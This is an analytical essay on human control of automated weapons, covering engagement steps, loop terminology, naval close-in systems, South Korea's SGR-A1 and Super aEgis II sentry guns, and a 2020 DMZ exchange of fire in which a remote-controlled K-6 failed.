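# Who decides to fire: human and machine roles in border sentry guns and close-in defence systems

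## The steps from detection to firing, and the three forms of human control

Some armies and navies own guns that can find a target, follow it and work out where to aim without human help. Some can also open fire on their own. Sentry guns stand near a border or a base and watch for people and vehicles. Close-in weapon systems (CIWS) are short-range automatic guns or missile launchers, mostly on warships, that serve as the last defence against incoming missiles, aircraft or boats. Longer-range missile batteries such as the American Patriot work on similar principles.

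*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces automatic air defence back to an American system of the Second World War and counts 89 countries that own some form of it. Guns that detect people are much rarer, and the survey found three models, all from South Korea or Israel.

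When a gun can find and track a target by itself, the person may still decide nearly everything that matters, or nothing. The usual assurance that there is "a human in the loop" does not settle which. To find out, one has to break the act of shooting into steps.

### One intruder, seven steps

The engagement sequence has seven steps: detect, classify, prioritise, aim, authorise, fire and stop. Suppose a figure walks towards a border fence at night. A gun stands on a post behind the fence, with a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a cable to a control room.

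The first step is detection, in which software picks out a warm, moving shape and sounds an alarm. A soldier watching a screen could do the same, but soldiers tire and look away, and armies want such machines mainly for this job. Boulanin and Verbruggen suggest that sentry guns, as their owners now use them, are really "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems".

Next, a person or a machine has to classify the shape. The software compares it with stored patterns. A match indicates that the shape is probably a person and not a deer, but not whether that person is an infiltrator, a smuggler, a deserter or a farmer. To find out, the operator, the person at the weapon's controls, can zoom in, call out through a loudspeaker, or radio the nearest patrol to ask whether one of its men has wandered off.

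If there are three figures, they must be ranked by priority. A program can do this by distance or by any other rule that somebody wrote beforehand. An operator at a fence can usually rank targets unaided, but nobody could do so against a salvo of missiles. The gun can then be aimed by fire control, the sensors and computer that work out where to point it and when to shoot, or by an operator with a joystick. A gun that a person aims and fires from a distance through cameras is called a remote weapon station. Few people object to a machine that aims, but once the barrel follows the figure by itself, the operator's only remaining task may be to press a button.

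The next step is authorisation, the decision that this figure may be shot. The operator may share this decision with a commander who has the authority to order or permit fire. The commander may be elsewhere and know only what the operator reports. Both act under rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom they may use force. A machine can authorise fire only in the sense that it applies a human decision, made earlier, perhaps weeks earlier, that the gun may shoot at anything that meets certain conditions. Whoever made that decision approved a class of targets without seeing this one.

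A trigger pull or an electrical signal fires the gun. The last step is stopping. If the person being fired on falls, turns back or raises both hands, the burst has to end. A human operator can let go of the trigger, while an automatic gun stops when its conditions for firing no longer hold or when a supervisor cuts it off. Stopping the gun does not affect rounds already fired.

### Three labels

Discussion of a human in the loop goes back at least to a 1965 NASA review. The three-way division now common in debates about weapons follows Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that particular engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself within set limits while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects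 targets and fires without real-time supervision. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, also from 2012, uses the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for the second case, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out.

The labels cover only a small part of the seven steps, namely who authorises firing and who can stop it. They don't cover who classified the target, on what information or in how much time. One operator watches a figure at the fence on video for a minute, gets no answer to a warning, consults a commander and presses the button. Another presses it after seeing a radar symbol marked "hostile" for two seconds. Both operators are in the loop. One of the main complaints in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case for dropping the vocabulary altogether, is that the concept sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement.

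Air defence systems differ greatly in how much time they leave a person to intervene. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 of these systems and gives reported response times of around six seconds for several CIWS. That is the time the machine takes from detection to firing in automatic mode, so a supervisor who means to stop a wrong shot has to notice it, judge it and act within the same six seconds. In 2003 a Patriot crew had about one minute, according to the British Ministry of Defence, and still shot down a friendly British Tornado over Iraq.

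Writers also disagree about where one label ends and the next begins. Bode and Watts borrow a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top, a person deliberates about a specific target. In the next three steps, a person picks from the program's list, approves the program's choice, or has a limited time to veto it. At the bottom, no person takes part. Bode and Watts class the person who approves as "on the loop", because that person only reacts to what the machine proposes. Under the Human Rights Watch definition, the same person is "in the loop". Bode and Watts have a point, since under time pressure an approval can become no more than a veto that nobody has time to use. But an outsider has some hope of finding out whether a gun can fire without a person's approval, which makes that the better dividing line for comparing weapons.

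Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop also depends on how much the loop includes. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if it includes the decision to switch the system on, but on the loop if it includes only the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. *Principles into Practice* gives a military example, an air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies an aircraft as hostile and launches the missile, which then finds the aircraft with its own radar. The pilot is in the loop for the launch and out of it for the guidance. In the encyclopedia entry *Warfare*, Reitinger classes a sentry gun that a commander can turn on and off as out of the loop, because once active it selects and engages targets on its own. That seems right for a gun that nobody is watching, since an off switch amounts to supervision only if someone is watching and has time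 to reach it. Human Rights Watch similarly groups weapons whose supervision is nominal with those that have none.

DiNapoli would give up the labels, but they are still useful when applied only to a single engagement, where they show whether the gun needs a person's consent to shoot. It is a mistake to consider only that question.

### Capability, configuration and use

Much public confusion comes from failing to distinguish what a weapon can do, how its owner has configured it, and how a crew uses it on the day. For example, the South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to carry out the whole sequence by itself, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added safeguards and three modes, one for each form of human control. DODAAM reported that every current user had chosen the mode with a human in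 the loop. A newspaper that calls the gun a killer robot could therefore be right about its capability, while an official who insists that a soldier always decides could be right about how it is configured. Establishing how a particular crew used the gun would require separate evidence.

Human control in use is the hardest of the three forms to establish, even after a disaster. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system, shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran. By the Iranian account, the operator tried to reach higher command for authorisation but could not get through. Bode and Watts could not establish whether the system was in manual or automatic mode. One commentator thought automatic mode might have led an inexperienced crew into an accidental launch. Bode and Watts lean towards manual, because Iran said the crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise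 missile, and the two fly so differently that the software should not have confused them.

The way crews work can also weaken human control. If automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) leads an operator to approve every alert without looking, a gun that formally requires consent will behave much like one that does not.

### Why people are harder to classify than missiles

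A missile can be recognised by how it moves. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe three tests that the American Phalanx, the best-known naval CIWS, uses to sort targets: whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is travelling. The gun engages only objects within a band of speeds, and the crew can adjust the limits. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. In air defence generally, crews also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft as a safeguard, and many larger systems carry identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but cannot prove that one is hostile. IFF is uncommon on CIWS.

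Sentry guns rely mainly on heat and movement, which don't distinguish a soldier from a shepherd. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that sentry guns were the only weapons using automatic target recognition against people, and that the software could establish only that the target was human. False detections also rose in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and newer software can look for a rifle or a uniform. But whether someone may lawfully be shot often depends on what that person is doing and why, since some farmers carry rifles and a soldier in full uniform may be trying to surrender.

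Faster targets leave less time for a person to decide whether to fire. Someone walking at an ordinary pace needs about six minutes to cover 500 metres, while a missile at roughly the speed of sound covers five kilometres in 15 seconds. The missile is the easiest target for a machine to classify, but it leaves a person the least time. Human judgement is needed most when the target is a person on foot, and there is usually time for it unless an attacker is already close or already shooting. The military case for automatic fire is therefore much stronger on a ship's deck than at a border fence.

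### When approval amounts to control

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful human control over a particular decision to fire. The operator must understand how the system works and chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, must understand the situation, and must be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it. In practice, that scrutiny requires a source of information other than the machine. Bode and Watts add that the operator must also have the power to abort.

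At the fence, the first condition means knowing, for example, that the thermal camera performs badly in fog. The second means knowing that a patrol is out or that villagers gather firewood nearby. A second camera or a telephone line to the patrol would help meet the third.

The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 shows why the conditions matter. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. There was a human in the loop, and the decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on radar, far longer than a CIWS engagement allows. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed it was a fighter descending to attack. The display may have contributed to the mistake. The system had automatically given the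 airliner a new track number without the captain's knowledge, and the old number now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier.

Bode and Watts arguably put too much weight on the last few seconds, since people also control a weapon beforehand by limiting what it may shoot at, where, and for how long. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, has argued on similar grounds that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful control, because they work within tight parameters, target munitions rather than people, and allow a human override. Bode and Watts answer that such limits can fail, that the override often gives little real control, and that long use of these weapons has quietly lowered the standard of control that states accept. Advance limits surely give people more control over open sea than at a fence where civilians come and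 go. Since few air defence crews in automatic mode could meet all the conditions, these work better as questions than as a pass mark: whether the operator understands the gun and its weak points, what the operator knows about the scene around the target, whether anyone can question the machine's choice, and whether anyone can stop it in time.

### How good is the evidence?

Official inquiries are the best source. Investigators can examine records and question the crew, and their findings sometimes embarrass the service that commissioned them. But inquiries mostly follow accidents, so routine use goes unexamined. Manuals come next, though crews don't always follow them. Military officers who speak on the record give their name and rank, but they also have an interest in reassuring the public. Journalists who visit a site see the real equipment, but only what their hosts choose to show them.

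Manufacturers' claims deserve less trust because they may exaggerate or understate a system's autonomy. Bode and Watts cite a remark from a British parliamentary report that defence companies "play up the sophistication and autonomy of their products in marketing" and play it down before bodies such as the United Nations. The public rarely hears about failed tests. The least reliable claims are hearsay, repeated from article to article until nobody can say where they began. Even respectable publications can rely on thin sourcing. SIPRI's survey states that all users of the Super aEgis II keep a human in the loop, but it took this from a BBC article, which reported what the company said. The manufacturer is therefore the only source for the claim, however often later writers repeat it.

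It would help most to know which mode a crew normally uses and which rules of engagement bind it, but both are mostly secret. Boulanin and Verbruggen found too little information to compare the rules for different air defence systems, and could only assume that CIWS normally run with a human on the loop. The rules also change. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, after the captain had held fire. The United States then gave its commanders in the Gulf more freedom to shoot first, and the *Vincennes* was operating under those looser rules when it shot down Flight 655 a year later.

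## South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II sentry guns

The Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between North and South Korea is about 250 kilometres long and four kilometres wide, and both armies have watched it since the armistice of 1953. South Korean soldiers watch from guard posts (GPs) inside the zone and from general outposts (GOPs) along the fence on its southern edge. The work is tedious and takes many people. Popular Science (2010) put the South's forces at 655,000, compared with more than a million in the North. Kumagai (2007), in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, suggested that robots might let the government cut the two years of military service then required of every young man.

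Samsung Techwin, now Hanwha Aerospace, developed the SGR-A1 with Korea University and had it ready in 2006. DODAAM, a younger firm that started out making simulators, finished the Super aEgis II in 2010. The South Korean army appears to have tried out the SGR-A1 at a guard post with an operator in charge, and the Super aEgis II seems to have gone mainly to the Gulf. This public evidence falls well short of showing that machines already decide whom to shoot on the Korean border, although writers on autonomous weapons often cite one gun or the other as proof.

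### How the SGR-A1 works

The SGR-A1 is a fixed gun with two sets of sensors. *Samsung Techwin's latest*, an IFSEC Global article on the version called the SGR-1, describes a surveillance module that combines a low-light camera with a thermal camera and detects unidentified objects automatically. A tracking module then selects a priority target and follows it, either automatically or under manual control. A laser rangefinder measures the distance. The operator sits in a control centre and receives pictures and sound from the gun.

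The usual weapon is a Daewoo K3, a light machine gun that The Register (2007) called a fairly straight copy of the Belgian Minimi. South Korea's Commerce Ministry said when it unveiled the robot that it could also fire rubber bullets and sound an alarm, The New York Sun reported in *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*. The 2010 version could carry a 40-millimetre grenade launcher.

Pattern-recognition software distinguishes people from animals and other objects. Published figures for its range run from about two to four kilometres by day, partly because they measure different things. The ministry said that the robot could distinguish a person from a vehicle at 1.2 miles by day and at half that distance by night. Detecting movement is easier and works from further away. The gun's range is much shorter, about 800 metres according to Velez-Green (2015) in *The South Korean Sentry*, an essay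 defending such weapons. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* reported that the robot could identify and shoot people more than two miles away, which seems to confuse the cameras' range with the gun's.

The gap between the recognition range and the gun's range gives the operator time. By the ministry's figures, someone walking across open ground would take nearly 15 minutes to cross that gap by day and about two minutes at night. Hills and trees shorten those times, and a runner would halve them, but they are still far longer than the few seconds a naval gun's crew may have.

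By most accounts the robot can also challenge an intruder through a loudspeaker and use voice recognition to check the reply for a password. As with IFF, only a correct reply proves anything, because a defector would not know the password and someone several hundred metres away in the wind might not hear the question. In 2007 The Register saw no sign in Samsung's material that the gun could give a warning before firing, so the company may have added the feature later or not advertised it at first.

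The robot could reportedly recognise surrender too. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention arms held high, and Velez-Green mentions a person who drops a weapon and raises both hands. Human Rights Watch (2012) published a 2007 photograph of a test in which a soldier played a surrendering enemy. Samsung does not seem to have published how often the software got this right, or how it would classify a wounded man who could lift only one arm. The feature is slightly odd on a gun that always waits for a person, since an operator watching the video can see raised hands. It makes more sense if the designers were at least thinking about automatic fire.

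### Whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself

Reports of an automatic mode go back to 2007. That year, Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team that built the robot, told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the publisher of Kumagai's article, that a human should make the "ultimate decision about shooting". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could also make the decision. The remark alone does not settle this, because an engineer might say the same about a gun that cannot fire without human consent. According to a more explicit report that California Polytechnic State University prepared for the US Office of Naval Research in 2008, either a soldier fires the gun manually or the robot fires it in a "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode".

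Velez-Green also cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several publications, including the *International Review of the Red Cross*, the BBC and *The Atlantic*, and calls the reports reliable, but cites nobody who had watched the gun fire without an order. Several of these writers may have relied on the same one or two documents, in which case their number adds little support. The peace campaign Korea Peace Now (2020) later wrote in a factsheet that "various sources confirmed" the robot's ability to act autonomously.

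Samsung denied more than once that the SGR-A1 could fire automatically. In 2007 the company told *Popular Science* that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak went further and said that the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire" at what they detected. The 2007 statement describes how a crew fires the gun in one mode and leaves open whether it has another, whereas Huh ruled out automatic fire altogether. Huh also had a motive to deny an automatic mode. Velez-Green argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to one if it existed, and quotes the campaigner Peter Asaro on the "bad press" that the South Koreans had already received.

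Boulanin and Verbruggen, writing for SIPRI, agree with Samsung. They say the SGR-A1 could only alert an operator, who then took over, spoke to the intruder and decided whether to shoot. Their footnote cites only a 2007 article in *Jane's Defence Weekly* about the Israeli army's deployment of a different gun, Sentry Tech, on the Gaza border. The article is a doubtful source on the SGR-A1, so their account may not independently confirm Samsung's.

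The caption of the Human Rights Watch photograph describes the robot as "a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon" that can fire if a human grants the command. This is useful evidence of human control because Human Rights Watch was starting a campaign against autonomous weapons at the time and would have had reason to highlight a gun that already fired by itself.

The two sides may also have been describing different machines. Early accounts call the gun the SGR-A1 and give a price of about $200,000. Much of the coverage in 2010 calls it the SGR-1 and gives a price of 400 million won, or about $330,000. If the early version had an automatic mode and the later one did not, Huh's denial and the reports it contradicted could both be true. An automatic mode would have been a small addition either way, because a gun that can already follow a target and hold its aim needs only an electrical signal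 to the trigger to fire. In 2013 TribLive mentioned experts who thought an operator could hack the robot to let it make its own lethal decisions.

Accounts of how the army used the gun in 2010 agree much more than accounts of what it could do, and all of them have an operator giving the order to fire. According to Popular Science, the robot alerts a command centre, and an operator tries to identify the threat using the robot's cameras and microphones, then tells it to fire or stand down. This clearly keeps a human in the loop. Army Technology's account is more troubling, because the operator may order the robot to fire after failing to identify the threat over the audio or video link. This may only be a clumsy description of an intruder who will not answer. Read literally, it means that the operator could shoot someone because nobody knew who it was, and the operator's approval would then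 be little evidence of who or what the target was.

Each gun reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. Boulanin and Verbruggen took this from a July 2010 article by Jon Rabiroff in *Stars and Stripes*, the US military newspaper. If this is right, the operator watching the screen needed the commander's agreement before the gun fired. It is unclear from this account whether the commander saw the same images or relied on the operator's report.

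### Whether it ever stood in the DMZ

The South Korean army seems to have tried armed robots in the DMZ twice. According to StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), the first attempt was a year-long test that ended in the autumn of 2007, after which South Korea halted its plans to replace human guards along parts of the zone. The sensors had been too weak and unreliable to detect refugees or North Korean soldiers trying to cross. Samsung was one of the contractors, so the robot was probably the SGR-A1.

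The evidence for the second trial is better. Agence France-Presse reported in *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) that a defence ministry spokesman confirmed on 13 July 2010 that the military "has been testing such robots along the border". The South Korean news agency Yonhap reported that the army had installed a unit in June at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ. A military official said that the trial would last until the end of the year and that, if it succeeded, guns would go to guard posts along the whole zone. Rabiroff had reported much the same a day earlier. According to the opening of that article, which a forum user called Summer Wine (2010) copied out, officials refused to give the number of robots or their positions, and the operators worked from a command centre just outside the southern boundary of the DMZ.

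Neither the English-language nor the Korean press seems to have reported how the trial ended. In 2013, TribLive still described Samsung as planning to deploy the gun on the border. Two years later, Velez-Green wrote that several units were reportedly in operation. But in 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that the gun had never been in the DMZ, that the army had used it experimentally in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that it was already out of service.

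Boulanin and Verbruggen's reason is that the armistice bans weapons from the DMZ. But both sides have been building guard posts there since 1963, and South Korea keeps heavy machine guns at its own, so the ban evidently does not stop the army from putting weapons in the zone. Their footnote on the use in Iraq and Afghanistan also cites Rabiroff's article, whose headline places the robots on the DMZ. They could still be right if "fielded" means regular service and excludes a six-month trial.

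Recent articles can repeat old text, which gives the impression that the robots are still there. StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026) states that South Korea installed unmanned towers with machine guns along the DMZ sixteen years ago, and that the last two North Korean incursions were "four years ago". StrategyPage (2010) used the same phrase about the same incursions in July 2010, so the passage is not evidence about the border in 2026.

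Korean reporting from later years concerns cameras and fence sensors, which South Korea did install on a large scale but which worked poorly. Yang, in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*, counted 2,749 malfunctions and errors in the surveillance system at the general outposts between September 2015 and August 2020, about one and a half a day. All the bidders for the contract had failed the original tests, and the military then relaxed its requirements. Even so, later projects suggest that the army still wanted surveillance machines, whatever it had concluded about the gun. DMZ War's *DMZ Tech & Robots* quotes a report of a contract worth 3.6 billion won for better sensors to detect infiltrators, and Dominguez and Cazalet, in *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems*, describe trials of a robot on rails and of software that analyses video and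 sound.

The army most likely put at least one SGR-A1, or its successor, at a guard post inside the DMZ in June 2010, ran it with a human in the loop, and never adopted it widely. The ministry's confirmation and Yonhap's account are strong evidence that the trial took place, but there is no comparable evidence for a line of armed robots along the border.

### The Super aEgis II and its three modes

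DODAAM's gun is heavier. Its standard weapon is a 12.7-millimetre machine gun, and the turret can also take a 40-millimetre grenade launcher or surface-to-air missiles. The turret turns through a full circle at 60 degrees a second, and a gyroscope steadies the cameras and barrel against recoil. DODAAM says the gun can detect and lock on to a person at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres by night. Boulanin and Verbruggen also relay a claim that it can sense explosives under a person's outer clothing, and reports that DODAAM was working on software to tell friend from foe by their uniforms.

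A uniform would be useful evidence about a target, but it could also mislead the gun. Infiltrators can wear South Korean uniforms, and a North Korean soldier who defects will probably arrive in a North Korean one.

The Super aEgis II has a speech interface for questioning and warning the people it detects. DODAAM introduced three modes to reassure buyers. In the mode that keeps a human in the loop, the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command to shoot.

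The password protects against an unauthorised person at the controls and perhaps against a careless press of the button. It gives an authorised operator no information about the person on the screen. It also does not bind the owner, because most of the safety features can be changed at a customer's request so that the gun detects a target and then fires automatically, according to StrategyPage (2020). An outside observer could not tell from the turret which mode was in use.

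There is some doubt that DODAAM introduced human control of the Super aEgis II because buyers asked for it. A New Atlas report from when the gun was new already described a manual mode alongside an autonomous one that would be "firing first and asking questions later". The safeguards added at buyers' request may therefore have been the password and the supervised mode, with manual control available from the start. The account of buyers' influence also suits DODAAM best, because it shows the company responding to customers' requests for caution.

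DODAAM told one BBC reporter, Simon Parkin, in 2015 that every user kept a human in the loop. The statement deserves some weight because DODAAM presumably knew how the guns were set when it delivered them. But the company could not vouch for how buyers would set them afterwards, and the statement is now eleven years old.

According to Parkin's article, those buyers included the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which used the guns to protect air bases and some critical infrastructure. SIPRI's map also lists both countries among those that "allegedly" use such weapons. Automatic fire is harder to use safely at an air base than on an empty border strip, because mechanics, contractors and delivery drivers come and go all day and some will stray towards the fence. StrategyPage said in 2020 that it was unclear whether the gun had ever fired on people in automatic mode, and no later account seems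 to show how the Gulf buyers use it.

The claims that the Super aEgis II has been used in combat or on the Korean border are weaker still. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention an allegation that the South Korean army used the Athena, a version of the gun on an unmanned vehicle, in Iraq. One of their two sources is a Russian-language web page from November 2005, five years before DODAAM finished the Super aEgis II, so that page can hardly be about this product. StrategyPage (2011) reported that the gun was in towers along the DMZ, with human operators controlling its fire. But the site had described such towers in very similar words in July 2010, in the week when news of Samsung's trial came out, and may have given them the wrong name. Army Technology found no confirmation that the Super aEgis II was on the border. Some accounts also wrongly identify it as the remote-controlled machine gun that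 failed to fire at a guard post in 2020.

### Velez-Green's case for an automatic sentry

Velez-Green argues that an automatic gun on South Korea's border with North Korea could prevent a war, while most participants in the debate assume it would be a danger. His essay responds to campaigners who fear that autonomous weapons will make it easier for states to fight and so make conflict more common.

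The argument starts from the claim that leaders attack when they expect to gain territory, resources or influence and think they have a good chance of winning. A stronger defence lowers that chance, and losing a war one has started is usually worse than never starting it. South Korea's defence depends partly on sentries who get tired, bored and frightened, and Seoul lies only about 35 miles from the DMZ. A gun that monitors the border continuously and raises the alarm would help even if a human still decided whether to fire.

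Velez-Green then claims that a human on the loop, who can stop the gun but doesn't have to approve its fire, would deter North Korea more than a human who must consent first. People are bad at controlling several machines at once, so attackers who came in waves, or at many points together, could overwhelm the operators. Waiting for consent also gives a sniper a moment to get away. A gun that fires unless somebody stops it avoids both problems, so North Korea would face a greater risk of failure and be less inclined to attack.

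Velez-Green limits the proposal to places where civilians do not go. According to the essay, Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy. Velez-Green finds this reasonable there but would not accept it on the US-Mexico border. Under the proposal, the guns should be fixed and short-range so that nobody could use them for conquest, and an operator should be able to shut them down remotely or by hand at the gun.

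The point about overload is sound, but whether it applies depends on how many guns each operator watches. On flat, open ground a gun that reaches 800 metres to either side would cover 1.6 kilometres, so roughly 160 could cover the whole line. With the reported crew of two per gun, that would take a little over 300 people on duty at a time. This is not many for an army of South Korea's size, and no operator would have to follow more than one screen. Automatic fire becomes necessary only if the army wants a few operators to handle many guns, so to that extent Velez-Green is arguing for a saving in staff.

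It is also doubtful that such guns could add much to deterrence. In a full invasion, a fixed machine gun would be an easy target for artillery, and the North's leaders would presumably worry far more about the South's army and its American ally than about light weapons. The guns would matter more against raids by small parties. The argument also has an internal problem, because a weapon can deter only an enemy who believes it exists, yet Velez-Green says that South Korea could not admit to having an automatic mode. Rumours might still deter the North, since its officers can read the foreign press, but they would work just as well if the guns had no such mode.

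The assumption that everyone in the zone is an enemy is the weakest part of the case. Most North Korean refugees travel through China, as Velez-Green points out, but some cross the DMZ. In November 2020 Yang reported in *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate* on a controversy over sensors that had failed when a defector crossed the fence in the east. In 2009 a South Korean fleeing arrest crossed into the North. South Korean patrols also enter the zone, and civilians live inside it in the farming village of Daeseong-dong. A defector is also likely to behave just like an infiltrator, moving at night and keeping low to avoid the North's guards.

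Recognition of surrender would protect some of these people, but only if they knew to raise their hands, did so in time, and did so in a way the software accepted. Velez-Green concedes that the operator probably could not save the first victims of a mistake and could only stop the gun to prevent more deaths. The operator would therefore probably be too late to save a defector walking alone.

That first burst could also start a crisis if it hit a North Korean soldier who had wandered too far on patrol. Shooting on this border does not always escalate. In the two incursions that StrategyPage dated to about 2006, South Korean troops fired and the northern soldiers retreated. But those troops could see the intruders turning back and hold their fire, and their commanders could explain afterwards why they had shot. An automatic gun would have to recognise a retreat as reliably as an approach. The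 fence sensors had no guns attached, so their daily faults caused only missed alarms and wasted trips. Software can also have hidden flaws that were deliberately planted. Yang reported in the same article that, according to a South Korean lawmaker, military investigators had found malicious code in coastal surveillance equipment from a Chinese supplier.

The best version of Velez-Green's proposal would keep a human in the loop in peacetime and allow automatic fire only on a commander's order during a general attack, when lone defectors would be rare and waves of attackers likely. Whether such fire would be lawful is a separate question. The changeover would be difficult because a commander would have to decide within the first few minutes whether an invasion had begun, possibly relying on data from the same sensors that had been raising false alarms all year.

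## Remote-controlled machine guns at South Korean guard posts

The South Korean army later armed its border posts with machine guns that a soldier fires from indoors. These are ordinary remote weapon stations, far simpler than Samsung's SGR-A1, and nobody seems to claim that they can choose a target. There is much better evidence of how soldiers use them than there is for the SGR-A1, because one broke down during an exchange of fire with North Korea in May 2020 and the military had to explain what had happened.

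### A gun fired from the control room

The K-6 is South Korea's version of the American M2 heavy machine gun. It fires 600 12.7-millimetre rounds a minute and is effective to about 1.8 kilometres, according to The Korea Times' *Army guards western border without loaded ammunition* (2026). The remote version adds daylight and thermal cameras, and a soldier aims and fires it from the post's control room. The programme began in March 2013 and the first installations were finished in 2016, according to Cha's *Analysis of Remote Controlled Weapon Station(RCWS) Operational Alternatives* (2024), a study from South Korea's Agency for Defense Development. Cha assumes two remote-controlled stations at each forward post, one with the machine gun and one with a 40-millimetre grenade launcher.

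The soldier is indoors because the gun is an obvious target. Yang's *Three Unresolved Questions About the GP Shooting* says both armies usually keep the guns at their posts aimed at the posts opposite, so that soldiers can hit those posts at night or in fog. Anyone standing behind a K-6 would be in the line of fire. In 2016 the South Korean army promised that the new system would save soldiers' lives and make their fire more accurate. It also said soldiers in the control room could watch, day and night, for distant movements that the naked eye would miss.

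People must still carry out nearly every step of the engagement sequence. Cha recommended automatic target detection for the next version, which suggests that the installed guns do not have it, so a soldier must notice something on the screen or hear of it from a sentry. The operator then points the gun, waits for an order and fires, so a human is clearly in the loop. But the operator sees only what the cameras show, and the person who gives the order may see less.

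### The exchange of fire on 3 May 2020

At 7:41 on a foggy Sunday morning, the crew of a guard post in Cheorwon, in the central DMZ, noticed flashes, heard something hit the outer wall and felt the building shake. Visibility was between 500 metres and one kilometre. The fullest account of the next 37 minutes comes from Yang, who heard it from military officials ten days later.

The post commander rang the emergency bell, and by 7:45 everyone was ready for combat. At 7:51 the deputy commander found three bullet marks below the bulletproof window of the observation room. A fourth turned up at 8:05. All four were within one or two metres of each other. The post commander judged that the shots had come from the North Korean post to the right.

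At 7:56 the commander of the battalion responsible for that stretch of the line ordered the post to fire back. The commander had left work at four the previous afternoon and received the report while travelling to work that morning.

From 8:01 to 8:04 the crew tried and failed to fire the K-6 from the control room, under the post commander's direction. The assistant gunner made three emergency repair attempts, but they failed because the firing pin, the metal rod that strikes the cartridge to set it off, had broken. Yang later wrote that the barrel had burst, but the military confirmed that the pin had broken.

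The regimental commander, who was following events over a video link, then ordered the crew to use a K-3, the light machine gun that Samsung had also fitted to the SGR-A1. They moved one across their post and at 8:13 fired 15 rounds at the lower part of the North Korean post. The post commander found part of a round on the ground and identified it as 14.5-millimetre ammunition from a North Korean heavy machine gun. At 8:18 the division commander ordered the crew to fire a K-6 by hand because it was the closest match for that weapon, and they fired another 15 rounds at the North Korean observation post.

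Yang's shorter report from the same day, *Remote K-6 Did Not Operate During GP Response Fire*, puts the regimental commander's order at 8:03, which is probably a mistake because the crew was still struggling with the remote gun then. The longer report also puts the first return shot 22 minutes after the discovery of the bullet marks and 32 minutes after the first impact, and both intervals lead to 8:13. The findings of United Nations Command (2020), the American-led body that supervises the armistice, also have the South returning fire after 32 minutes. These intervals give the time of the first shot rather than the order. The regimental commander could have given the order at 8:03 and waited ten minutes for the K-3, but Yang's longer report describes the crew moving that gun quickly.

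The UN Command concluded on 26 May that both sides had broken the armistice, the North with its four rounds and the South with its two volleys. It could not establish whether the North had fired deliberately, and the North never formally answered its questions. South Korea's military thought from the first day that the North's shots were an accident. Its reasons included the fog, the North Korean guards' change of shift at that hour, and the sight of North Korean soldiers walking about without helmets. Yang doubted this, because four hits so close together looked aimed. But if the North Koreans kept their gun trained on the post, as Yang says both sides usually do, an accidental burst would have landed in much the same place.

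The South Koreans therefore fired 30 rounds at people who may have shot by mistake, more than half an hour after the last incoming round. No machine forced them to decide quickly. The broken pin gave the chain of command an extra nine minutes to reconsider, but two more senior officers ordered fire with other guns. The firing breached the armistice even though humans had complete control of the weapon.

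### Who could order the post to fire

Yang reported in *JCS* that on the day of the exchange the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who oversee all operations along the border, announced that troops had fired on the judgment of "the on-site commander". Most people would take that to mean the officer inside the post. The order had come from the battalion commander, who was on the way to work. When this emerged, a military official explained that "commander" meant someone at company level or above, and that the on-site commander was the battalion commander.

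Critics complained that the post had violated the principle of "action first, report later", under which soldiers who come under fire respond before asking permission. The Joint Chiefs replied that a battalion commander normally orders fire from heavy weapons such as the K-6, but that the post commander may act without waiting for that order. By that account, the rules would have allowed the crew either to wait or to fire first.

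Two people can therefore authorise the same gun to fire, and they are likely to know different things. The post commander had heard the impacts and could see the camera picture and send someone to look at the wall, but had just come under fire. The battalion commander was safe and presumably calmer, but relied on a report from people looking into fog. The Joint Chiefs did not explain how sure a post commander must be about who fired before acting alone, or whether the exception lapses once the incoming fire has stopped. The rules of engagement may well cover both points, but they are not public.

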